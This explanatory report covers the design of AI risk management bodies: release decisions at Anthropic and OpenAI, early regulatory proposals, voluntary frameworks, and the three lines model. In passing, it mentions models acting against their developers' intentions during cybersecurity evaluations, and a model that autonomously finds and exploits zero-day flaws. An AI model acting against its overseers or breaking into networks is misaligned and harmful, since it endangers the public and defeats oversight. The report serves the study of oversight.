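# How Bodies That Manage AI Risk Are Designed, in Companies and Governments

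## What an AI risk management body does

An AI risk management body is a standing committee, office, institute or agency that assesses the dangers of AI systems, decides what to do about them, or checks the people who decide. Companies that build AI have such bodies, and so do many organisations that only use it. Governments also run them, some to control the software that public agencies use and some to supervise industry. Many are recent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 AI companies with a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on the tests it will run and the safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. The number had more than doubled within the year. In surveys of a wider range of organisations, collected by Spink and Davis in *Designing AI Governance Structures* (2025), 55% of 1,808 respondents worldwide reported an AI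 board and 33% of 418 Australian respondents reported an AI risk or governance committee. Spink and Davis think the share across the whole economy is probably well below these figures, because the surveys lean towards large firms.

Bodies with similar names can do quite different work. It is easiest to see the differences inside a single decision.

### One release decision, five jobs

In February 2026 the US developer Anthropic began using an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, inside the company. In testing, this frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That skill can be used both to patch networks and to break into them. Anthropic decided against a general release. According to its *System Card* (2026),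 the safety document for the model, it gave access only to a limited set of partners that maintain important software infrastructure, and restricted them to cybersecurity work.

Before anyone could decide, someone had to assess the risk by working out what harm the model could do, how likely that harm was and how severe it would be. Much of the evidence for a risk assessment comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic's specialists combined automated tests with trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks. Outside groups, including government organisations, ran their own tests.

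Accepting or refusing the risk is a different job, because test results alone can't settle it. Risk acceptance is the decision to go ahead despite the risk that remains after safeguards. Under Anthropic's written procedure, the specialists' findings go to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who determines how a new model changes the company's published view of its risks. The decision to withhold Mythos Preview came about differently. Anthropic says in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework, did not require it to withhold the model, and the account of the release decision names no person or committee that made it.

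The people who manage a risk also need oversight, which means supervision by someone who can question or overrule them. OpenAI gives assessment, acceptance and oversight to different people. Under its 2025 safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, top leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can recommend release, further testing or stronger protections. Anthropic has a stronger check for special cases. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the board and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve if the argument for going ahead rests partly on how little risk a model adds to what already exists.

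An auditor checks whether tests happened when the policy required them and whether they could have caught the danger, but leaves assessment of the model to others. The auditor then gives a board or the public assurance, which is an independent judgement on whether risk management works. Anthropic's review of its own first year under the policy gives an idea of what such checks find. It lists a round of evaluations that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which may well be right, but that judgement was not independent. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

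The remaining job is to enforce rules from outside, which matters when a whole company has already decided what to do. In June 2026 Anthropic launched two successor models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It suspended access to both on June 12 after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The directive did not need any internal committee's agreement. Access returned on July 1.

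A "safety committee" might do one or more of these jobs, so its title is a poor guide to what it can prevent.

### The risk management cycle

Older industries have a standard procedure for managing risk. The usual reference is *Risk management* (2018), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization that is better known as ISO 31000. It defines risk very broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", including good effects. A company that applied this definition to its own objectives could list a delayed launch in the same risk register as an attack on a hospital. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, therefore prefer the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a related document on safety, where risk is the probability and severity of harm to people. This report uses that definition.

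Before the cycle starts, an organisation sets its scope and its criteria, including how much risk it will tolerate. The steps below show the cycle for a model that might help with cyberattacks.

1. **Identify.** List what could go wrong and through whom, for instance a criminal group that uses the model to find flaws in hospital software.
2. **Analyse.** Estimate likelihood and severity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document that the company wrote to meet Californian and EU law, sorts cyber capability into three tiers. At the bottom is help comparable to public resources or with known methods of attack. At the top is a model that, without human intervention, develops working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems.
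3. **Evaluate.** Compare the estimate with the criteria. The vocabulary is a trap here, because ISO's "evaluation" is this comparison, while AI researchers use the word for a test of a model. The researchers' sense is the one that applies elsewhere in these chapters.
4. **Treat.** Choose a response. Treatment is wider than mitigation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, since it also covers passing a risk to someone else or accepting it. Anthropic's first treatment of the cyber risk was to withhold the model. Its second, in June, was to release one model in two forms, which Anthropic (2026) describes: Mythos 5, and a general-use version, Fable 5, with extra safeguards. On some topics a query to Fable 5 gets its answer from Anthropic's next-most-capable model instead.
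5. **Monitor.** Watch what happens and go round again. Later in 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

The first three of ISO's five steps make up risk assessment. Communication and record-keeping continue throughout all five. The standard is guidance, and ISO notes that it cannot be used for certification.

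The results of risk management depend on the risk criteria and on who sets them. A company that sets its own criteria and measures itself against them can complete every step of the cycle and still accept a risk that the public would refuse. In aviation, the regulator sets the criteria. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit on catastrophic failures, which is fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. They argue that regulators should likewise set the tolerable level of AI risk, through a democratic process. At the time, they found no AI developer that stated its tolerance in such terms. Developers set it implicitly through the safeguards they chose, so outsiders could hardly tell what it was.

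The measurements are also uncertain. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may reveal more later. Its initial tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new tier but cannot establish that it has, so the company makes the final decision using what it calls a holistic judgement. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored so high on many of its most objective tests that they can no longer distinguish between levels of capability. The company relied instead on performance trends, which it calls highly noisy, and on the impressions of its staff.

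### Who knows and who gains

That last detail bears on the central difficulty in designing these bodies. The people who know most about a model built it and have worked with it for months, and they usually gain from its release through revenue, shares or a lead over competitors. The people who answer for the harm, such as a minister after an attack on hospitals, know least and find out late. An outsider with access can rerun a test, but not several months of staff impressions. If assessment keeps moving from test scores towards insiders' judgement, this gap in knowledge will probably widen as models improve.

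A body that judges AI risk from inside a company has a conflict of interest, while an outside body avoids that conflict but loses much of the inside knowledge. Either can be captured, meaning that it serves the interests of those it is meant to check. The familiar cause is dependence on the company, which may pay the body, appoint its members or one day employ them. A less obvious cause is the company's control of information. Independence alone does not prevent capture, because a reviewer with no stake in the company will still tend to reach the company's conclusions if they see only the material it selects.

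Insiders at AI companies have reputations and consciences that can keep them from acting recklessly, and Anthropic did hold back a product it could have sold. But nobody could have predicted that choice from its published policy, and a risk management body exists partly so that outsiders don't have to guess what a company will do.

The EU has tried to deal with the conflict by dividing up the roles. Its main AI law, the AI Act, places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, the executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, who must not also run research or product development, monitors those risks. A board committee or similar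 body oversees both, and someone else provides assurance. This arrangement is close to the "three lines" model common in banking. The roles are formally separate, but everyone except the outside auditors still works for the same company or sits on its board.

### Five design variables

Five properties largely settle whether a body can do its job: its mandate, its powers, its independence, its expertise and its access to information.

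The mandate covers the body's written task and who can change or abolish it. Spink and Davis recommend a charter that fixes scope, decision rights and how disputes are escalated. Without a secure mandate, the rest of the body's design can disappear quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated entry in the OECD's international incident monitor, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). It is hard to tell from outside whether anyone now has those duties as a main task.

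A body's power is binding if others must follow its decisions and advisory if they may ignore them. The effect of a binding power also depends on what it covers. Companies that sign the EU code commit to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but each company writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets them.

The EU code offers a usable test of independence for outside evaluators. They must not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and they must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. Directors cannot meet that test, so another approach is to restrict what they may consider. When OpenAI restructured, its directors became obliged to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, not shareholders' financial interests. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026)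 calls this the most important concession that state attorneys general obtained. It is difficult for outsiders to check whether directors follow such a rule, because it governs their reasons for a decision.

Expertise is expensive, and public bodies compete for it with the companies they supervise. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted the AI safety unit of the European AI Office, which supervises the models the code covers, to grow to 100 staff. They praised the office's people but complained that nobody there had the job of following the frontier of AI development. They recommended copying the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, because it had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such hiring narrows the knowledge gap, but it also staffs a public body with the companies' former employees. Companies sometimes need outside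 experts too. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders to advise its teams.

The code is unusually specific about access to information. After releasing a model, companies are to give independent evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, because safeguards can hide what the model is able to do. Companies may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The AI Office receives a full report, including the company's reasons for releasing the model, by the time the model reaches the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company has acted in good faith and filed an interim version. The office can therefore examine a release decision but has little chance to influence it.

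### Three settings

These variables depend on who is governing whom. When a company governs its own models, its risk management body has easy access to information and expertise but little independence. Most of the examples so far come from this setting.

A government agency, such as a tax or benefits office, often buys the AI systems it uses, so the vendor may understand them better than the agency does. The agency gains from faster or cheaper decisions, but mistakes harm taxpayers and claimants who did not choose the system. Spink and Davis report that the Australian Tax Office first left AI to its existing risk and strategy committees, then added a dedicated Data and Analytics Governance Committee because it saw a need for stronger oversight.

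A government body that regulates companies can be independent and make binding decisions, but it starts with the least information. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, takes from the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin a list of what any risk-based regulator has to do: define whose risk counts, set the tolerable level, assess risks, sort them into categories, and tie the categories to institutions and resources. Fry doubts that AI always fits this scheme, because some systems present deep uncertainty, where nobody can calculate the probability or the impact, and a risk category then makes a guess look more precise than it is. Fry also objects that choosing whose risk counts is a value judgement that tends to leave out marginalised groups. This second objection applies at least as much to company committees, since a regulator answers to some public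 process and a committee may not.

In practice, company and government risk management overlap. The EU sets duties for frontier developers, and bodies inside the companies then do much of the work. At OpenAI, for example, the board of the company's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

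## What the frameworks of 2016 to 2023 recommended

Lawyers, civil servants and professional associations proposed designs for AI risk management bodies years before most frontier developers set up their own. Between 2016 and 2023, legal scholars mostly proposed new government institutions, some with strong powers. Expert groups, regulators and accountants mostly wrote advice, almost all of it voluntary, for organisations that were starting to use AI. The usual examples were car crashes, medical errors and biased hiring. Some of the ideas are a poor fit for a general-purpose model that can attack a hospital network, which is a different sort of problem.

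### Certification or approval by a government agency

Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) outlined a US statute that would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. The agency could not ban anything, so companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would face much harsher liability if those systems hurt someone.

Suppose an AI system that controls hospital equipment injures a patient. If the agency had certified the system, the patient would have to prove negligence, meaning that someone had designed, made or operated it without reasonable care. Without certification, the patient would need to prove only that the system caused the injury, a rule called strict liability. In that case, liability would also be "joint and several", so the patient could collect the full sum from any company in the chain, from designer to operator, which would then have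 to sue the others for their shares. A distributor would therefore have reason to examine an uncertified system before selling it. Scherer calls this indirect regulation based on "differential tort liability" (tort is the law of compensation for harm).

Scherer's proposed agency would have a policymaking part and a certification part. The executive would appoint a Board of Governors, with the legislature's approval, to make rules and publish the certification standards. Specialist staff would apply those standards to individual systems. An applicant would test its system in a closed environment under agency rules, then hand over its complete source code, test results and anything else relevant to safety. The staff would run further tests and could limit certification to certain settings. Scherer wanted people with AI training or experience in both parts of the agency, and considered juries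 a poor substitute because a litigant with enough money can find an expert to testify to almost anything. Legislators would keep the important power to ratify the agency's definition of AI, which determines what the agency controls.

Of the frameworks from this period, Scherer's deals most fully with who pays for harm. A victim who won a negligence case over a certified system could claim any shortfall from a fund run by the agency if every company behind the system was insolvent. But the fund would not cover uncertified systems. Their victims would find it easier to win in court but might still get nothing from a bankrupt defendant. A large enough accident would bankrupt almost any company, and the threat of liability deters much less beyond that point because a company cannot lose more than it has. Scherer partly concedes this, noting that if AI truly poses a catastrophic risk, a stricter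 regime might be necessary, like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before anyone sells it.

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) argued for a federal agency with powers ranging from mild to strict. At the mild end, the agency would set standards and classify algorithms by how well people can predict and explain them, so that most ordinary software would escape scrutiny. It could also order companies to disclose how an algorithm works and what errors it tends to make. For the most dangerous uses, it could require approval before deployment. It might, for example, approve a self-driving system only for highways. It could also punish anyone who sold an unapproved algorithm or used an approved one for a purpose the agency had not approved.

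One argument for the agency is that courts would struggle with the cases. If a hiring algorithm rejects too many women, the cause might be a typo in the code, biased training data or chance, and a victim might never find out which. Tutt also opposed dividing the work among existing regulators, because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aeroplane, and two agencies could then regulate it differently. Tutt accepted that industry might capture an agency with such broad authority but thought the likely alternative was "incoherence and inaction".

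Much of the case rests on the FDA's history. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a medicine that contained diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze, without testing it for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children, and in 1938 Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale. That power had a gap, because doctors could still try new drugs on patients as long as they called it an experiment. The American company that applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, had already distributed tens of thousands of doses this way. A regulator with power only over the sale of AI would have a similar gap, because a developer can use a powerful model internally before selling it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

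An algorithm's safety can be harder to prove before release than a drug's. Tutt gives a sample standard for self-driving cars, under which a company must show with 95% statistical confidence that its algorithm has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If fatal accidents are independent and happen at a constant rate, a fleet would have to drive about 265 million miles without one to meet this standard. Nobody can do that before the cars reach the road, so the agency would have to rely on simulation or allow a few cars on the road at a time. Regulators have no equivalent of miles driven for testing whether a model might help with one catastrophic attack.

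Tutt was less sure who should run the agency, but preferred the model of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that then had a single director whom the president could not dismiss at will. A federal appeals court had just ruled that arrangement unconstitutional, so Tutt added that a commission might be necessary. The Supreme Court also ruled against the bureau's structure in 2020.

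### Stix's kit of parts

By 2021 the EU had moved from debating whether to regulate AI to deciding how. The European Commission proposed the AI Act that April, and someone would have to carry it out. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) sets out the choices involved in building a new AI institution, grouped by purpose, geography and capacity, but does not recommend a single design.

Purpose is what the institution is for, and Stix describes four roles it might take. A hypothetical European AI Agency shows how they differ. Suppose safety assessments of high-risk AI systems are slow in some member states and sloppy in others. As a coordinator, the agency would bring national authorities together to share information and apply the law consistently. As an analyser, it would collect data, find out which systems were assessed slowly and recommend more assessment bodies for them. As a developer,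 it would write proposals that decision-makers could adopt directly, such as one to add a new kind of system to the law's high-risk list. As an investigator, it would audit the assessment bodies themselves. One institution could combine several of these roles.

The roles face different problems of independence. An analyser risks capture if it gets its data, or even its questions, from the organisation it studies. An investigator has to stay independent of the people it investigates while still getting up-to-date information from them. Stix thinks much depends on whether the investigator has a legal right to internal documents or must rely on goodwill.

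Geography covers which countries belong to the institution and where it has authority. More members make it more representative but probably slower to act. A small group of rich countries may disregard the concerns of everyone else.

Capacity covers equipment and people. Stix recommends that governments have their own computing power, data and testing facilities, so that officials can check what companies tell them about the technology. Without these, companies can become the only source of information on what is technically possible and can shape the rules to suit themselves. The staff should include technical, legal and social science specialists from varied backgrounds. Outside experts can help, but the body needs staff who know what to ask them. Hiring for expertise is harder at international bodies, because member countries usually expect a share of the posts.

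Stix excludes the role of enforcer from the paper's scope and leaves open whether an investigator should be able to reprimand anyone. An institution could therefore fill all four roles and still have no power to stop a release. This is a large omission because Stix argues that institutions are hard to change once they exist, so early choices limit what governments can do later.

### Advice for organisations

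The advice for companies and public agencies started from the more modest question of how to fit AI into their existing management. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The guidelines listed seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and accountability. They suggested that an organisation could appoint a person in charge of AI ethics or set up an internal or external ethics panel to provide oversight and advice.

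The guidelines came with a trial list of questions for checking a system against the requirements. After a pilot with over 350 stakeholders, the group turned it into the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). According to eucrim's *AI High-Level Expert Group Publishes Ethics Checklist*, the group thought a multidisciplinary team should complete the list, with members such as developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will use the system. Including front-line staff is a good idea because they often see failures first. But because the list is a self-assessment, an organisation that finds a serious problem can still go ahead with the system.

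Singapore published the first edition of its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* in January 2019 and the second a year later. The second edition, from the country's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), advised organisations to assign responsibility for each stage of AI deployment to specific people or departments. Organisations could also set up a coordinating body with relevant expertise and members from across the organisation. They could manage ordinary AI risks through their existing risk management structure and send ethical questions to an ethics review board. PDPC called the participation of top management and the board of directors "crucial".

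PDPC's examples of real companies are more informative than its general advice. Mastercard, the payments company, had a Governance Council that reviewed high-risk AI projects and could approve them, not just advise on them. Its members included the chief data, privacy and information security officers, along with data scientists and business representatives. The chair, however, was the executive in charge of Mastercard's AI centre, who presumably wanted AI projects to succeed. Projects with a low initial risk score went ahead without going to the council, which gives whoever sets the score in such a system a good deal of the council's power.

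At CUJO AI, a network security company, the roles overlapped even more. Its chief technology officer oversaw the teams that built and deployed the models, and sat on both the board that approved them and the group that checked their robustness. PDPC presented this as an example of clear governance. The arrangement probably was clear and may have worked well for a firm of that size, but it gave one person a part in assessment, acceptance and checking.

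PDPC also reasoned that the commercial risks of using AI are proportionate to its impact on individuals, which would mean that a company could protect the public by managing its own commercial risks. But a lender may lose very little when its software wrongly rejects a good applicant who never learns why. Scherer's scheme assumes the opposite, that companies will not pay for the harm they cause unless the law makes them.

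*Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice* (2020), by Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, makes 15 recommendations for engineering teams, their managers and the wider industry. Engineering teams should keep audit trails, which record what a system did so that investigators can reconstruct a failure, and should test for errors and bias. Managers should build a safety culture that includes an internal review board and reports of failures and near misses. Regulators, accounting firms, insurers, campaign groups and professional bodies should provide independent oversight across the industry. Having several overseers gives more people a chance to catch a mistake, and insurers at least have their own money at stake. Shneiderman did not settle which overseer should prevail if they disagree about a particular system.

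COSO, a group of US accounting and auditing associations, publishes a widely used framework for enterprise risk management, the practice of handling all of an organisation's risks together. FM magazine's *4 steps for businesses to establish an AI governance policy* describes how COSO's 2021 AI paper applied the framework's five components to AI, beginning with governance and culture. COSO recommended that a senior executive lead the AI programme and that each model have a risk assessment. This approach connects AI to a process that boards already understand. One weakness, which it shares with ISO 31000, is that harm to outsiders counts mainly when it threatens the organisation's own objectives.

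The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, organised its accountability framework around governance, data, performance and monitoring. It attached questions and audit procedures to each recommended practice. For example, an agency should define who is responsible for a system, and an auditor should look for documents that show it. This is more useful than a general principle because someone outside the agency can check whether it complied. GAO can report a failure to Congress but cannot order an agency to switch a system off.

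The last of these frameworks, and probably the best known, is the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", which applies to the other three, NIST asks organisations to document roles and lines of communication, train staff, involve a diverse team in decisions, and make executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk. Under "measure", regular assessments should involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. Under "manage", somebody must decide whether development or deployment should proceed, but NIST does not specify a committee or officer to do this.

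Mills, Casovan and Shankar write in *Navigating Organizational AI Governance*, a guide from about 2023, that people often mistake NIST's framework for a mandatory standard. They advise organisations to begin with a committee of senior leaders and connect it to existing bodies such as the board's risk committee. They also recommend clear escalation paths and decision rights, so that the new committee does not become a "shadow risk function" alongside the existing one. This sensible advice covers something that NIST left to each organisation to decide.

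### The proposals compared

In the table, "checks" covers review of the decision to accept a risk or of the process behind it.

| Framework | Who assesses | Who accepts | Who checks | Binding or advisory | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer, 2016 | Developer, then agency staff | Agency if it certifies; otherwise the seller, under strict liability | Courts, in damages cases | Certification optional, liability binding | AI specialists |
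| Tutt, 2017 | Company, through studies it develops with the agency | Agency, for the most dangerous uses | Courts or the agency's own judges | Binding | Central pool of algorithm experts |
| European Commission expert group, 2019 | Mixed team, mainly internal | Management | Ethics officer or panel; auditors in critical cases | Advisory | Technical, legal, procurement, front-line |
| PDPC, 2019 and 2020 | Departments that deploy AI | Management, or an internal council if the company creates one | Coordinating body, ethics board, top management | Advisory | Relevant expertise from across the organisation |
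| Shneiderman, 2020 | Engineering team | Management | Internal review board, outside auditors, insurers, regulators | Mostly advisory, with some regulation | Engineering, safety management, audit |
| Stix, 2021 | Analyser | Left open | Investigator | Depends on the mandate | Technical, legal, ethical, social science |
| COSO, 2021 | Management, model by model | Senior executives | Board of directors | Advisory | Risk, technology, business |
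| GAO, 2021 | Agency that uses the system | That agency's managers | Auditors and outside assessors | Advisory | Technical, legal, audit |
| NIST, 2023 | Staff, with independent assessors or non-developers | Executive leadership | Left largely to the organisation | Advisory | Diverse disciplines and backgrounds |

### What they agreed on and what they left open

Nearly all of the advice for organisations includes naming a person or group responsible for AI risk. Nearly everyone also wanted documentation and more than one kind of expert, but they differed on which kinds. Scherer wanted AI specialists who could spot a weak technical argument, while Stix wanted social scientists alongside the engineers. PDPC wanted people from across the company, which helps a committee understand the business but also brings in people who gain from a launch.

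These recommendations were easy to agree on, partly because an organisation can follow all of them without delaying any product. A harder test comes when a committee advises against a launch that the head of the product wants. Under Tutt's scheme, the launch would be illegal if the agency had not approved the product. Under Scherer's, the company could launch an uncertified product and accept strict liability. Under the voluntary frameworks, the outcome depends on rules that each organisation writes for itself. NIST's framework would at least make an executive responsible for the decision, but the executive can side with the product team, and the organisation doesn't have to tell anyone outside about the disagreement.

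Money gets little attention in the advice for organisations. A review board needs staff time, computing power and perhaps outside testers, and a company that controls the budget can weaken the board without changing its charter. PDPC says that staff with AI governance duties should have the resources they need, but leaves the amount to the organisation. Compensation for victims is mostly a matter for existing law.

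Most of the frameworks were voluntary, with exceptions such as Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions, which was mandatory for federal departments. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett later added some of the missing detail for companies by applying the three lines model and internal audit to AI developers.

### What became of them by 2026

Congress has created neither Scherer's certifying agency nor Tutt's FDA for algorithms. In 2023, leaders of AI companies unexpectedly revived the idea of prior approval. According to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in May that the US needed an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, took a similar position days later. No such agency followed. When the US government wanted two Anthropic models withdrawn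 in June 2026, it used export controls, which do not require a specialist AI regulator or a published safety standard.

Scherer's liability idea has developed into two proposals, one to protect certified products and another to protect researchers who test AI systems in good faith. The first has met with little enthusiasm. *Liability rules and standards*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, records that few commenters addressed legal safe harbours and that some of them doubted AI companies should have one. A number of commenters did want protection for researchers.

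Strict liability, the tougher half of Scherer's proposal, has gained more support, at least among people who draft bills. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal system of product liability for AI, which its drafters told Congress would give companies an incentive for safety. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that developers could face strict liability claims, while organisations that deploy AI could be liable for unauthorised modifications. Scherer had wanted courts to make a similar distinction when somebody altered a certified system. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. Its drafters also object to contracts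 in which developers pass liability to customers who have little ability to test the model.

Stix predicted that the EU would probably have an AI agency within ten years. The EU has so far set up the European AI Office inside the Commission and left much of the AI Act's enforcement to national authorities. The recommendation that governments do their own testing has been followed more closely. The UK's AI Security Institute is close to what Stix had in mind, though the paper does not discuss frontier models.

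The European guidelines had the clearest legal successor, the AI Act. Stix notes that the work on the guidelines supplied important material for the Act. Some of their themes, such as human oversight and transparency, became legal duties for high-risk systems. The guidelines themselves remain voluntary, and the Commission replaced their 2019 trial checklist with the 2020 version.

Singapore has revised its approach more than once but kept it voluntary. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced a framework for AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf, and said it builds on the 2020 framework. The government updated the new framework on May 20, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents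 do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes.

COSO's and NIST's documents were still in use as voluntary guidance when FM magazine surveyed the options in June 2026. But the article reports that Mirae Asset Securities was piloting AI for trading without a formal AI governance framework, relying instead on information security and guidance to employees. Auditors have used GAO's framework as a standard, including in a 2024 review of AI for cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security.

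NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024. A year later, the White House called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework. This would directly affect the framework's "govern" function, in which NIST had recommended that demographically diverse teams inform risk decisions.

A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives NIST's work some legal weight. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar recognised framework. This is a weak version of Scherer's bargain, in which a company gets legal protection in return for work on safety, but in Texas no agency examines the system first.

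## Dividing risk work inside a company

NIST asked organisations to make their executives responsible for AI risk, but did not specify who should give those executives evidence or who should question it. Banks and many other companies already used the three lines model, which divides this work between the people who own a risk, the people who monitor and challenge them, and the internal auditors who check both.

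Nobody is sure where the three lines of defence model came from. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mentions theories of a military, sporting or quality-control origin, and thinks the first explicit reference was probably in 2003. Regulators began to recommend the model after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. By 2015, 75% of internal auditors surveyed across 166 countries said their organisation followed it. Large technology companies seemed to be an exception. Schuett found no mention of the model in their filings with the US securities regulator, although they appeared to have internal audit units. He also found no public sign of it at research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind. The paper sets out how both kinds of company could adopt it.

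### The three lines in an AI developer

The first line consists of the research and product teams, whose managers must deal with the risks that the teams' work creates. The teams use test results, incident reports and legal requirements to estimate each risk, and then add safeguards, such as letting customers use a model only through a controlled interface. They also keep a risk register, a list of known risks and what the company is doing about each. Responsibility runs upwards from the head of a single project, through the manager of a wider research or product area, to an executive such as the chief technology officer. This line also reports the overall level of risk to the board. Schuett advises against splitting the top job between two executives, because each may then feel less responsible.

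The second line is the risk function, usually a risk management team with legal and compliance staff. It receives the product teams' registers, test results and plans, and indicators such as the number of incidents. It gives those teams policies, training and specialist advice, and challenges their work when an estimate looks too low or a safeguard looks weak. Its head, the chief risk officer, reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. Lawyers belong in the second line if they only advise, but with the product teams if they are responsible for ensuring the company complies with the law.

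Schuett would rather extend an existing risk team to cover AI than create a new one, and would generally not give the job to technical safety or ethics teams, because they rarely think of themselves as risk managers. That advice has drawbacks at a frontier developer, because existing risk teams at large technology companies mostly deal with lawsuits and reputation, and the safety researchers may be the only people who can tell a good test of a model from a bad one.

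The third line is internal audit, a unit of employees who work independently of management. They assess whether risk management works, which includes looking for ways around company policies and checking whether the three lines operate as intended. Auditors can draw on everything the other two lines produce, and they can interview staff or commission a red team, a group that tries to break or misuse a system. They report to the board, typically to its audit committee. Most members of that committee work part-time and, without internal audit, would depend on what executives tell them.

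### How a finding can get lost

Suppose a company plans to release a model in three weeks. An engineer has the model attack a copy of a hospital's network 40 times, and it breaks in three times. The company's previous model never broke in.

Under the three lines model, the finding's owner should be the manager responsible for the product's cyber risks, who would enter it in the register and propose a safeguard. But the head of research may assume that the security team is handling it, while the security team, which protects the company's own network, assumes that research is. The finding then stays in a test log, although nobody tried to hide it.

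Now suppose it does have an owner, who writes that the model fails more than 90% of the time and that the risk is acceptable. An analyst in the risk function should object that attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 7.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 40 attempts is 1 − 0.925⁴⁰, or about 96%. Real attempts are not independent, and a hospital might notice the early ones, so the analyst asks for more tests against a defended network, which would take a month. If the analyst's boss reports to the head of product, who has promised a launch date, the request may shrink to a note about monitoring the model after release. A chief risk officer with direct access to the board could take the disagreement there.

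Internal auditors would probably begin their work after the release. An auditor might pick a sample of old findings and trace each one from the test log to the final decision, asking who received it and what they did. An auditor without technical training can confirm that a form is marked "retested, no successful attacks" and has the right signatures, but may not notice that the retest was run with the model's safeguards switched on, or lasted a tenth as long as the original test. The audit unit may then give the board a clean report on a process that failed, which is arguably worse than no report.

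### The record in banking

Critics of the model in finance have described much the same failures. Schuett summarises a 2015 paper by Arndorfer and Minto, who argued that the people taking risks often had more incentive to make profits than to avoid losses. They also argued that risk functions were too close to the risk-takers, adopted their attitudes and often lacked the skill to challenge them, and that internal audit was only as good as the individual auditors. Other critics have pointed out that a risk function may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Davies and Zhivitskaya record a common complaint that the model creates a false sense of security, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

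One objection to the model is that it already existed when failures of risk management helped to cause the financial crisis. The model became much more popular after the crisis. Schuett takes the criticisms seriously but does not think they discredit the model as a whole, because the companies concerned may have implemented it badly and practitioners have since revised it. This reply is plausible but hard to test, because one can blame almost any failure on bad implementation. Arndorfer and Minto wanted to add a fourth line of supervisory authorities and external auditors, who would work closely with internal audit. Opponents of such changes say more lines would make the model too complicated.

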